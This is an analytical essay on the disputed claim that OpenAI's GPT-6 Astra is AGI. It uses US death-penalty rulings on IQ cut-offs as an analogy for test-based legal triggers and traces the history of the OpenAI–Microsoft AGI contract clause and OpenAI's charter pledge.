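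Critics objected for different reasons. Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities and predicted that Astra would fall short. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also denied that Astra was AGI, arguing that no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by, though this is a better reason to withhold judgment than to say no.

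On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument is about what models can do and how well people can control them, so it doesn't depend on whether any of them is called AGI.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its evidence about Astra came mainly from benchmarks. Besides its two scores on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields, with tools allowed).

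These percentages are hard to turn into a profile of strengths and weaknesses without human scores on the same tasks, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A score of 57.2% on questions written to stump experts may be higher than any single person could get, while 72.6% at operating a computer may be lower than an experienced office worker would get.

For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, two of the older tests, the Society's table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Newer models can usually do what older ones did, but assuming this is risky for the Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 largely because researchers told it to play a humanlike character, and only a new trial would show how well Astra plays one.

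Nobody had tested Astra directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The tests the Society collected include making coffee in a stranger's house, playing Atari games and driving a car. A model's results on such a list depend on who compiled it, and most current definitions would leave out the physical tasks.

The Society also considered OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of Astra's launch. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is strong evidence of OpenAI's progress, but a declaration about a particular model needs evidence from that model, and crediting Astra with the discovery combines the abilities of two systems.

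### One checklist says yes and another says no

The consultancy Forrester declared that Astra was AGI, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expects AGI to develop in four stages, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first, "competent AGI".

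The strongest evidence is for tool-building, because Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Forrester thinks Astra only just meets the criterion for learning, since what it learns disappears when the session ends. The evidence for collaboration is weaker still, because Astra can clarify what a user wants, though unreliably, but does not adapt to someone's preferences over months.

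Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance, but they are lenient. Its general definition of AGI requires autonomy across domains, whereas its first stage, competent AGI, requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore qualify as competent AGI without meeting the definition of AGI. The first stage also requires a system to do related tasks over several days, and Forrester cites no evidence that Astra can do this.

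The Marcus–Brundage list gives the opposite result. On launch day, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of its ten tasks. According to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news summary, he later credited Astra with one or two of ten criteria. Both counts are far below the eight required, but the bet's judges made neither of them, and the bet had more than a year left.

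Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the bet's mathematics task, but that task requires success on 20 published papers, and Astra worked on a single proof written by another AI model.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he answered Huang with a list of tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-quality screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated-adult standard concrete, but the list comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage agreed about ten months before that definition came out. Still, Marcus would probably have reached the same verdict using either the list or the definition, since the ten-domain definition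 allows no weaknesses.

### Rules without a result for Astra

None of the people arguing in September cited a ten-domain score for Astra. It would probably score higher than GPT-5, which was weak at inferring unstated rules, because Astra does this very well in ARC-AGI-3. But if Forrester is right that Astra's learning ends with each session, a strict grader would still give it little or nothing for long-term memory storage, and it would not qualify as AGI.

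Nobody cited a rating for Astra under Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI either. Its benchmark scores can't be used to assign one, because the levels depend on how a system ranks among skilled adults. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld does not mean that Astra outperformed 72.6% of office workers. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it comes from members of the public playing games.

OpenAI's charter definition is just as hard to apply. OpenAI can show that Astra is getting better at office work. On part of OSWorld 2.0, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher, according to Franzen. But applying the definition would require someone to decide which jobs count and how much supervision is acceptable. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that an OpenAI model had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but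 that he had to supervise it for three hours. That model was GPT-5.6, so his experience is poor evidence about Astra.

Halperin proposes looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They were far below that in September, and Astra's release hardly changed them. Halperin also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases.

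This is reasonable evidence that investors did not expect an economic transformation soon. It is weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI, because investors may be wrong, and a system could be able to do most jobs years before employers reorganise their work to use it.

### Judging the definitions

In June 2026, three months before these arguments, J. E. Aguilera Briones of the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México published a method for comparing definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

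- **Testability:** whether competent people could run the test and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** whether the definition fixes a wide range of abilities in advance, or requires success in conditions the system has not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** whether the definition states clearly if a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** whether the definition specifies which people or what standard the system has to match.
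- **Stability:** whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results.

The method gives no total score, because a total would hide the differences it is meant to show. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule.

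Aguilera Briones used five families of definitions to judge the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough |
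| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Graded capabilities (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Human cognitive profile (ten domains) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single proper definition, yields no verdict. The claim therefore succeeds under only one family of definitions, the one with the weakest ratings. Aguilera Briones explains that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult. The ten-domain definition requires a system to match such a person across the whole range of abilities, whereas the claim counts only the tasks on which the machine outperforms that person.

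The result should be treated with some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other judges would give the same ratings. The family that certified the claim was also at a disadvantage, because its ratings are for an example that Aguilera Briones assembled from common arguments, while the other four ratings are for published definitions. The example's low ratings partly reflect how little detail it contains. A supporter of the claim could get better ratings by fixing a broad set of tasks in advance and naming a comparison group.

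The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. The "no" under the efficient-learning definition relied on low scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest. AI systems have since done well on that test and, with the right harness, on ARC-AGI-3. Defending the "no" now depends on ARC Prize's view that its games are too limited to establish AGI.

The criteria and the audit still apply well to the September claims. Aguilera Briones writes that "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", and Huang's post contained no condition that Astra could have failed. Brockman works for the company that built the model, and no outside body had to confirm his view. He pointed to a US government review before release, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review is voluntary and is not official clearance. Forrester wrote and applied its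 own criteria, and it sells advice about the result. Marcus has money and his reputation at stake in his bet, but he and Brundage at least have to agree on the judges. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, and Aguilera Briones warns against treating them as proof.

Later models did not produce agreement either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best scores on ARC-AGI-3, but in early December Metaculus forecasters still expected the first general AI system to be more than three years away.

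## Clinical criteria and IQ cut-offs as legal triggers

People could go on disagreeing about GPT-6 Astra because no legal obligation depended on the answer. But American judges must rule when a prisoner facing execution claims to have an intellectual disability, because the state may not execute him if he has one. Some courts have relied on a single IQ score, and others on a set of clinical criteria.

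In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that states may not execute people with intellectual disability. The Court accepted that they can be guilty of crimes, but reasoned that their difficulties with reasoning, judgment and impulse control make them less culpable than the worst offenders. It left the states to work out how to identify them. In Daryl Atkins's own case, one psychologist had reported an IQ of 59, while another thought he was of at least average intelligence.

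### The clinical definition

Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability when a person meets three criteria:

- **Intellectual deficits:** the person reasons and learns much less well than most people, which usually means an IQ of about 70 or below.
- **Adaptive deficits:** the person has serious difficulty with the skills of daily life.
- **Onset during development:** both problems began in childhood or adolescence.

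The rule requires a person to meet every criterion, but a severe deficit in any one area of adaptive skills is enough to meet the second. Clinicians divide these skills into conceptual, social and practical ones.

The IQ cut-off of 70 is a statistical convention. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and about 2.3% of people score at or below it.

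A person who took an IQ test many times would get varying scores, because health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses all affect the result. The standard error of measurement describes the size of this variation. About two-thirds of a person's scores should fall within one standard error of their true score, which is the average they would get over many tests, and about 95% should fall within two.

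### What a score of 72 establishes

Suppose a defendant scores 72 on an IQ test with a margin of error of five points. His true score is probably between 67 and 77. If five points is two standard errors, and errors follow a bell curve around his score, there is about a one-in-five chance that his true score is 70 or below. If five points is only one standard error, the chance is about one in three.

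| Rule | Result for a score of 72 |
|---|---|
| Strict cut-off at 70 | The claim fails, and the court hears no other evidence |
| True score more likely than not to be 70 or below | The claim fails |
| Further evidence required if the margin of error includes 70 | The court considers his adaptive deficits |
| Fixed cut-off at 75 | The court considers his adaptive deficits |

The last two rules give the same result here because 75 is 70 plus the margin of error. They would give different results for a score of 74 on a more precise test with a margin of three points.

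### Hall and the strict cut-off

Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for a murder he committed in 1978. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and his trial lawyer compared his mental level to that of the lawyer's four-year-old daughter. But the IQ scores the judge admitted ranged from 71 to 80. Florida's courts required a score of 70 or below before they would consider other evidence of disability, so Hall's claim of intellectual disability failed.

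In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court found this rule unconstitutional by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Florida treated a score as conclusive when clinicians would consider other evidence, and relied on a scientific measurement while ignoring its known imprecision. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," he wrote. The majority held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits. It did not decide whether Hall was intellectually disabled.

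Justice Samuel Alito replied that a defendant normally has to prove he is more likely than not disabled. Under the majority's approach, a defendant could get past the IQ requirement with a much smaller chance of having a true score of 70 or below. The chance was about 17% in Alito's example of a score of 72 on a test with a standard error of two points.

He also argued that Florida already allowed for error by letting defendants take several tests. This works if errors are independent across tests. With a standard error of 2.5 points, someone whose true score is 68 has about a 21% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so on all four if they take four. Florida's rule could even be generous, because someone with a true score of 73 would have about a 39% chance of scoring 70 or below at least once in four tests.

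Kennedy answered that the test may be flawed, or examiners may give it badly in the same way each time, so even consistent scores are not conclusive. The calculation above would fail if the errors shared a cause. A more basic problem is that allowing several tests protects a defendant only if the court accepts the results. In Hall's case, the judge had excluded two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons.

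### Moore and the choice of criteria

Flexible criteria helped Hall, but Texas used them against Bobby James Moore, who had shot a store clerk in 1980. At 13, Moore did not understand the days of the week and could hardly tell the time. A Texas judge applied current clinical manuals, averaged six of his IQ scores to get 70.66, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The state's highest criminal court disagreed, rejecting most of the tests as unreliable and relying on scores of 74 and 78.

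The higher court also treated Moore's strengths as offsetting his weaknesses, which amounts to compensatory scoring. It noted that he had lived on the streets and had mowed lawns and played pool for money. The court then considered seven factors that Texas judges had devised in 2004 without citing any medical authority. They included whether family and friends had thought the person disabled, whether he could lie effectively, and whether the crime took planning.

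In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected these factors, and five voted to overturn the Texas court's decision. Under Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion, states have some flexibility but may not disregard current medical standards. Moore's IQ score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79, so the Texas court had to consider his adaptive deficits. It could not ignore the lower part of the range because he had probably been depressed or had made little effort. Ginsburg added that clinicians look for deficits and do not let unrelated strengths cancel them out. She also noted that Texas used the latest psychiatric manual to diagnose young offenders in its juvenile system but an outdated definition in death-penalty cases.

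Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that clinicians should set clinical standards and judges should decide what the Constitution forbids. He noted that one of the two leading manuals advises against using a prisoner's behaviour in prison as evidence of his adaptive skills, while the other allows it with caution. A court that has to follow "the medical community" may therefore still have to choose between experts.

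Moore scored more than two standard deviations below average on a standard test of adaptive, or everyday, skills. The state's expert discounted the result because she had given him zeros for tasks he had never had a chance to learn, such as writing a cheque and using a microwave oven.

### Hamm and five scores

Neither case established what a court should do when a defendant has several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a murder in 1997, had five: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All are above 70, but some of their margins of error reach 70 or below. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the justices discussed several ways of combining such scores:

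| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range around the lowest score | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

A federal trial judge had found the scores inconclusive and called Smith's a "close case". She used none of these methods as a formula, so she also considered his school records, his trouble with everyday tasks such as buying groceries, and the experts' opinions, and decided that he was disabled. Two of the experts had measured IQs that favored the opposing side. The state's expert measured 74 but said Smith was not disabled, while an expert for Smith measured 78 but said he was.

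On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without ruling on the question. The vote was 5–4 (News From The States, *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution*, 2026). The decision that spared Smith therefore stands, but the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider scores from several tests (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

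Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, supported the dismissal. She argued that clinicians have no single required formula for combining scores, and that none of the experts in the case had used one. The experts and the judge had considered each score's margin of error together with the other evidence. She thought it would be especially risky for the Supreme Court to choose a formula that the lower courts had never examined.

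Alito, who wrote the main dissent, considered it indefensible to rely on the bottom of the range around the lowest score, as an appeals court had appeared to do in an earlier ruling. He imagined someone who takes a test every year at school and scores between 80 and 100 eleven times and 71 once. Nobody would conclude that this person's IQ was 70 or below, but a rule based on the lowest score would still require a court to consider his adaptive deficits.

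Alito recommended a composite score, which psychologists calculate from all the results together. For someone with several low scores, the composite is usually lower than the average, because fewer people do badly on five tests than on one. If each of Smith's tests had a standard error of three points and the scores had a correlation of 0.9, his composite would be 73.5, with a 95% range of 70.8 to 76.3. If the correlation were 0.8, it would be 72.3, with a range of 69.4 to 75.2. Alito's most rigorous method would therefore let a court reject the claim on IQ alone if the correlation were 0.9, but not if it were 0.8.

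The justices also disagreed about whether to trust high scores more than low ones. Alito cited research suggesting that high scores deserve more trust, since anxiety, tiredness or deliberate failure can lower a score. A prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly, although two of Smith's scores came from his school years. Sotomayor cited a professional association's warning that when all the scores are near the boundary, the true score may be even lower.

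### When clinicians move the line

A legal rule based on clinical criteria can also change when clinicians revise those criteria. In 1992, what is now the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities raised its IQ cut-off from 70 to a range of about 70 to 75. About 4.8% of people score 75 or below, so using 75 instead of 70 would roughly double the number who could meet the intellectual criterion. The number diagnosed would rise by less, because a diagnosis also requires adaptive deficits.

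By 2000, only four states used the 1992 definition, while 44 still used the one from 1983, according to a textbook cited in Alito's dissent in *Hall*. In 2002, the association returned to a cut-off of about 70. A person with an IQ of 73 could therefore have met the association's intellectual criterion in 1995 but not in 1985 or 2003, without any change in his abilities.

Alito saw this as a reason not to make constitutional law depend on professional associations. Ginsburg answered in *Moore* that newer manuals reflect better understanding. Both points have some force. A law that names a particular edition is predictable but may preserve a mistake, while a law that refers to current standards lets a private body change who qualifies.

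### Predictability and discretion

Alito's best argument for a numerical cut-off is that similar defendants should get similar results. Without clear IQ rules, he warned in *Hamm*, these cases become "little more than battles of experts". Both lower courts had admitted that the outcome of Smith's case largely depended on which expert the trial judge believed. Alito also thought that details such as whether a defendant cooked his own food had little to do with culpability, and reduced culpability was the reason for the ban. Clinicians developed their criteria partly to decide who needs help, and a person can need a lot of help with daily life for reasons that don't make him less responsible for a murder.

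Kennedy makes the best argument against a strict cut-off. He argues that the test is not precise enough for one, and that a mistake can mean executing someone whom the Constitution protects. His argument is especially strong for scores within a few points of 70, where repeating the test could easily reverse the result, and much weaker for someone who consistently scores 90.

The cases also suggest that a numerical cut-off removes less discretion than Alito hoped. Moore's average IQ score was 70.66 or 76, depending on which tests the judge accepted. Sotomayor noted that one of the methods Alito considered reasonable lets an expert make "a judgment call" about where a defendant's scores cluster. But considering more evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the Texas factors showed.

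Agreement among experts may not be enough either. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that the law did not allow his execution. Lawyers for both sides agreed that he should be able to present his evidence to a state appeals court, according to Runnels (2026) in *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate*.

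Anyone who writes an AI test score into a contract or law will have to settle similar questions in advance, including which results count, how to combine them and who has to prove what. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ far more than Smith's five IQ scores do. One option is to use the number only for clear cases. If the pass mark were 75 and the margin of error five points, a system scoring above 80 would pass and one scoring below 70 would fail, while an independent panel would examine anything in between using published criteria. The parties would still have to agree on the test and the panel, but a one-point difference near the pass mark would no longer decide the outcome by itself.

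## Contracts and pledges that depend on AGI

When OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to AGI in 2019, they had only a one-sentence definition of it, whereas American judges deciding who has an intellectual disability have IQ tests and clinical manuals to help them. The companies revised the arrangement several times and dropped it in April 2026.

The definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not specify how to measure "most". A system might outperform people in 60% of all occupations, but those occupations might employ only 40% of workers. The system would qualify if "most" were measured by the number of occupations, but not if it were measured by the number of workers.

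### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

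As of 2023, OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft had no seat on the board.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. OpenAI's wording excluded only the AGI system itself, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Even losing only the AGI system would have been costly, because customers usually want the newest model.

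According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was originally meant to stop a single profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world. But it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, and OpenAI's own board would make the decision.

### The $100 billion threshold

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information, a technology news site, reported the agreement in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to meet both.

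The figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure at the time, which capped investors' returns. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Tying AGI to the cap made commercial sense, because Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

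A profit threshold is reliable, since two accountants will usually reach similar figures. But it is not a valid measure of general capability, because profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or might earn nothing from a general system that it gave away. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could have kept Microsoft's rights in place for years after most people agreed that AGI had arrived.

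The reported wording was also harder to check than a plain profit figure because it required systems with the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profit. Anyone applying it before OpenAI had earned that much would have had to forecast sales and costs, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests in how high the forecast was.

### From the board to an expert panel

By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in a serious dispute over the clause. Sam Altman was suggesting that AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and benchmark-hacking. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI refused to drop the clause.

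However, OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and Microsoft had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished the conversion by the end of the year.

Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel" (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the models counted as AGI. The verdict still affected Microsoft's exclusivity, the payments it received from OpenAI and its access to confidential research methods.

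| | As OpenAI described it in 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if the panel agrees | Nobody needs to |
| Licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | To 2032, including AGI | To 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | For pre-AGI technology only | Until AGI | None |
| Rights to research methods | Not specified | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if earlier | Not mentioned |
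| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap |

The panel of outsiders was a sensible protection against a premature declaration, because OpenAI had the most to gain from declaring AGI. But the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, what evidence it would examine or how many members had to agree. If the panel had only the charter's definition to work with, its members would have faced the same questions as OpenAI's board about what counts as "most" work.

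The same agreement also set a threshold that is easier to measure, based on computing power, which engineers can measure without deciding what intelligence is. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits.

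### The end of the clause

When OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI reassured people that their own deal still stood. They wrote that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" but did not state the definition. The 2019 contract was still secret, and the public knew of the profit figure only from news reports, so outsiders could not tell exactly what had stayed the same.

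Two months later the companies changed the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. The Information put the limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

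The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way. Greg Brockman's September remark that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports their interpretation.

AGI may still be a trigger in another contract. Shortly before the Amazon deal, The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* examined the filings and found that Amazon would have to invest the rest after either a listing or a milestone that the companies had blacked out. Amazon would have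 five business days to pay once the milestone was reached.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone was not AGI. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, and this milestone would trigger a payment, so he did not rule out AGI as the milestone.

### The pledge to help a rival

OpenAI's charter also pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

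This trigger is a forecast, so it could apply before anyone had built AGI, when stopping a race would still be useful. But someone would have to estimate the odds, and OpenAI did not say who. Whether the trigger applies also depends on the definition of AGI. Metaculus forecasts from early December 2026 gave a better-than-even chance of a "weakly general" system within two years, but not of a "general" one. Those forecasts do not cover which company would succeed.

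The pledge is also hard to apply when several companies are close together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone will build AGI within two years, and OpenAI and four rivals are equally likely to be first, so each has a 16% chance. If "success" means building AGI first, no rival meets the condition, even though this is the kind of race the charter warned about. If it means building AGI at all, several rivals could meet the condition at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help.

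OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the pledge as evidence that the company's incentives were sound. The pledge's current status is unclear. Altman's new list of principles, *Our principles* (2026), was published on 26 April, the day before the Microsoft amendment, and left the pledge out. It said instead that OpenAI expected to need to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for another project.

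OpenAI did not formally withdraw the charter, which was still on its website in June. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he gave no reason for omitting the pledge. A commitment to collaborate is much weaker than a commitment to stop competing, because a company can share safety research with a rival while trying to beat it. It would be unwise to rely on the original pledge now.

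### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, tried to have a court decide whether AGI had arrived. In his first lawsuit, in February 2024, he argued that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. As evidence, he claimed that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* objected that other tests had shown reasoning to be a weakness of GPT-4.

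Musk also argued that the board could not be trusted to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Most of its members had left after it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him. In a passage of the complaint quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Musk called the new members "ill equipped by design" to make that judgment independently.

Musk's argument about the board was better than his argument about GPT-4. If the board owed its position partly to Altman and Microsoft, as he alleged, it might have avoided a declaration that would hurt Microsoft. As for GPT-4, a system can reason better than the average person and still fall short of the charter's definition if it cannot do most jobs on its own. GPT-4 also did badly when Hendrycks and colleagues later graded it on their ten domains.

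Musk dropped the case a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In August 2024 he filed another suit in federal court. The complaint, which legalpdf reproduced in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, asked the court to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's "next generation" language models were AGI. If the court had agreed, Microsoft would have lost access to GPT-4o, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

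No court decided the point. Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, was about whether the company had betrayed its mission as a charity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In May, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, but The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicted that any appeal would concern the filing deadline. By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had removed AGI from their agreement.

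### Why the companies gave up the clause

The vagueness of AGI as a contract term does not fully explain why the companies acted when they did. They had known the definition was vague since 2019 and kept it for almost seven years, and they could have written a clearer one in 2026 but chose not to. Vagueness may still be part of the explanation, since the profit figure and the expert panel both look like attempts to fix it.

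Vagueness became a bigger problem as AGI seemed to get closer, because a company can more easily tolerate an unclear condition that it doesn't expect to need for decades. The Decoder reports that people laughed at the clause in its early days. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that by early 2026 Altman was calling AGI a "near-term thing" and gave this as a reason for not signing new deals that would end when it arrived.

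The companies' opposed interests made the unclear meaning of "AGI" a bigger problem. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so if OpenAI had avoided $10 billion in payments, Microsoft would have recovered only about $2.7 billion through its stake. Opposed interests are normal in contracts and rarely cause trouble when both sides can check whether a condition has been met, but here the condition was unclear and each company had a reason to interpret it differently.

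Commercial reasons best explain the timing. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that The Information identified this as the immediate cause of the April negotiations. Foley notes that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google, so in the new agreement Microsoft largely approved what was already happening. One analyst she quotes thought the agreement might also distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers. Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

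Commercial reasons don't fully explain the April agreement, because the companies could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and left the payments tied to AGI. Instead, they chose a date and a cap, and presented the new terms as bringing "certainty". Most likely, a dispute over cloud sales led them to renegotiate, and both were glad to drop a condition they expected to fight over. This is an inference, since outsiders have no record of the negotiations.

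### Whether a checklist would have worked better

A set of criteria would have given the expert panel a standard to apply. The ten-domain framework requires full marks in every domain, and GPT-5 fell far short of that. Microsoft would have had no reason to fear a surprise declaration in October 2025, because it would clearly have failed under this framework.

The companies would still have had to agree on the rule. Under an eight-of-ten rule, OpenAI could have declared AGI with GPT-5 if the pass mark were 40%, but not if it were 41%. With billions of dollars at stake, each side's lawyers would have argued for the pass mark that favored their client. They would also have argued about the harness and about half-points for reasoning.

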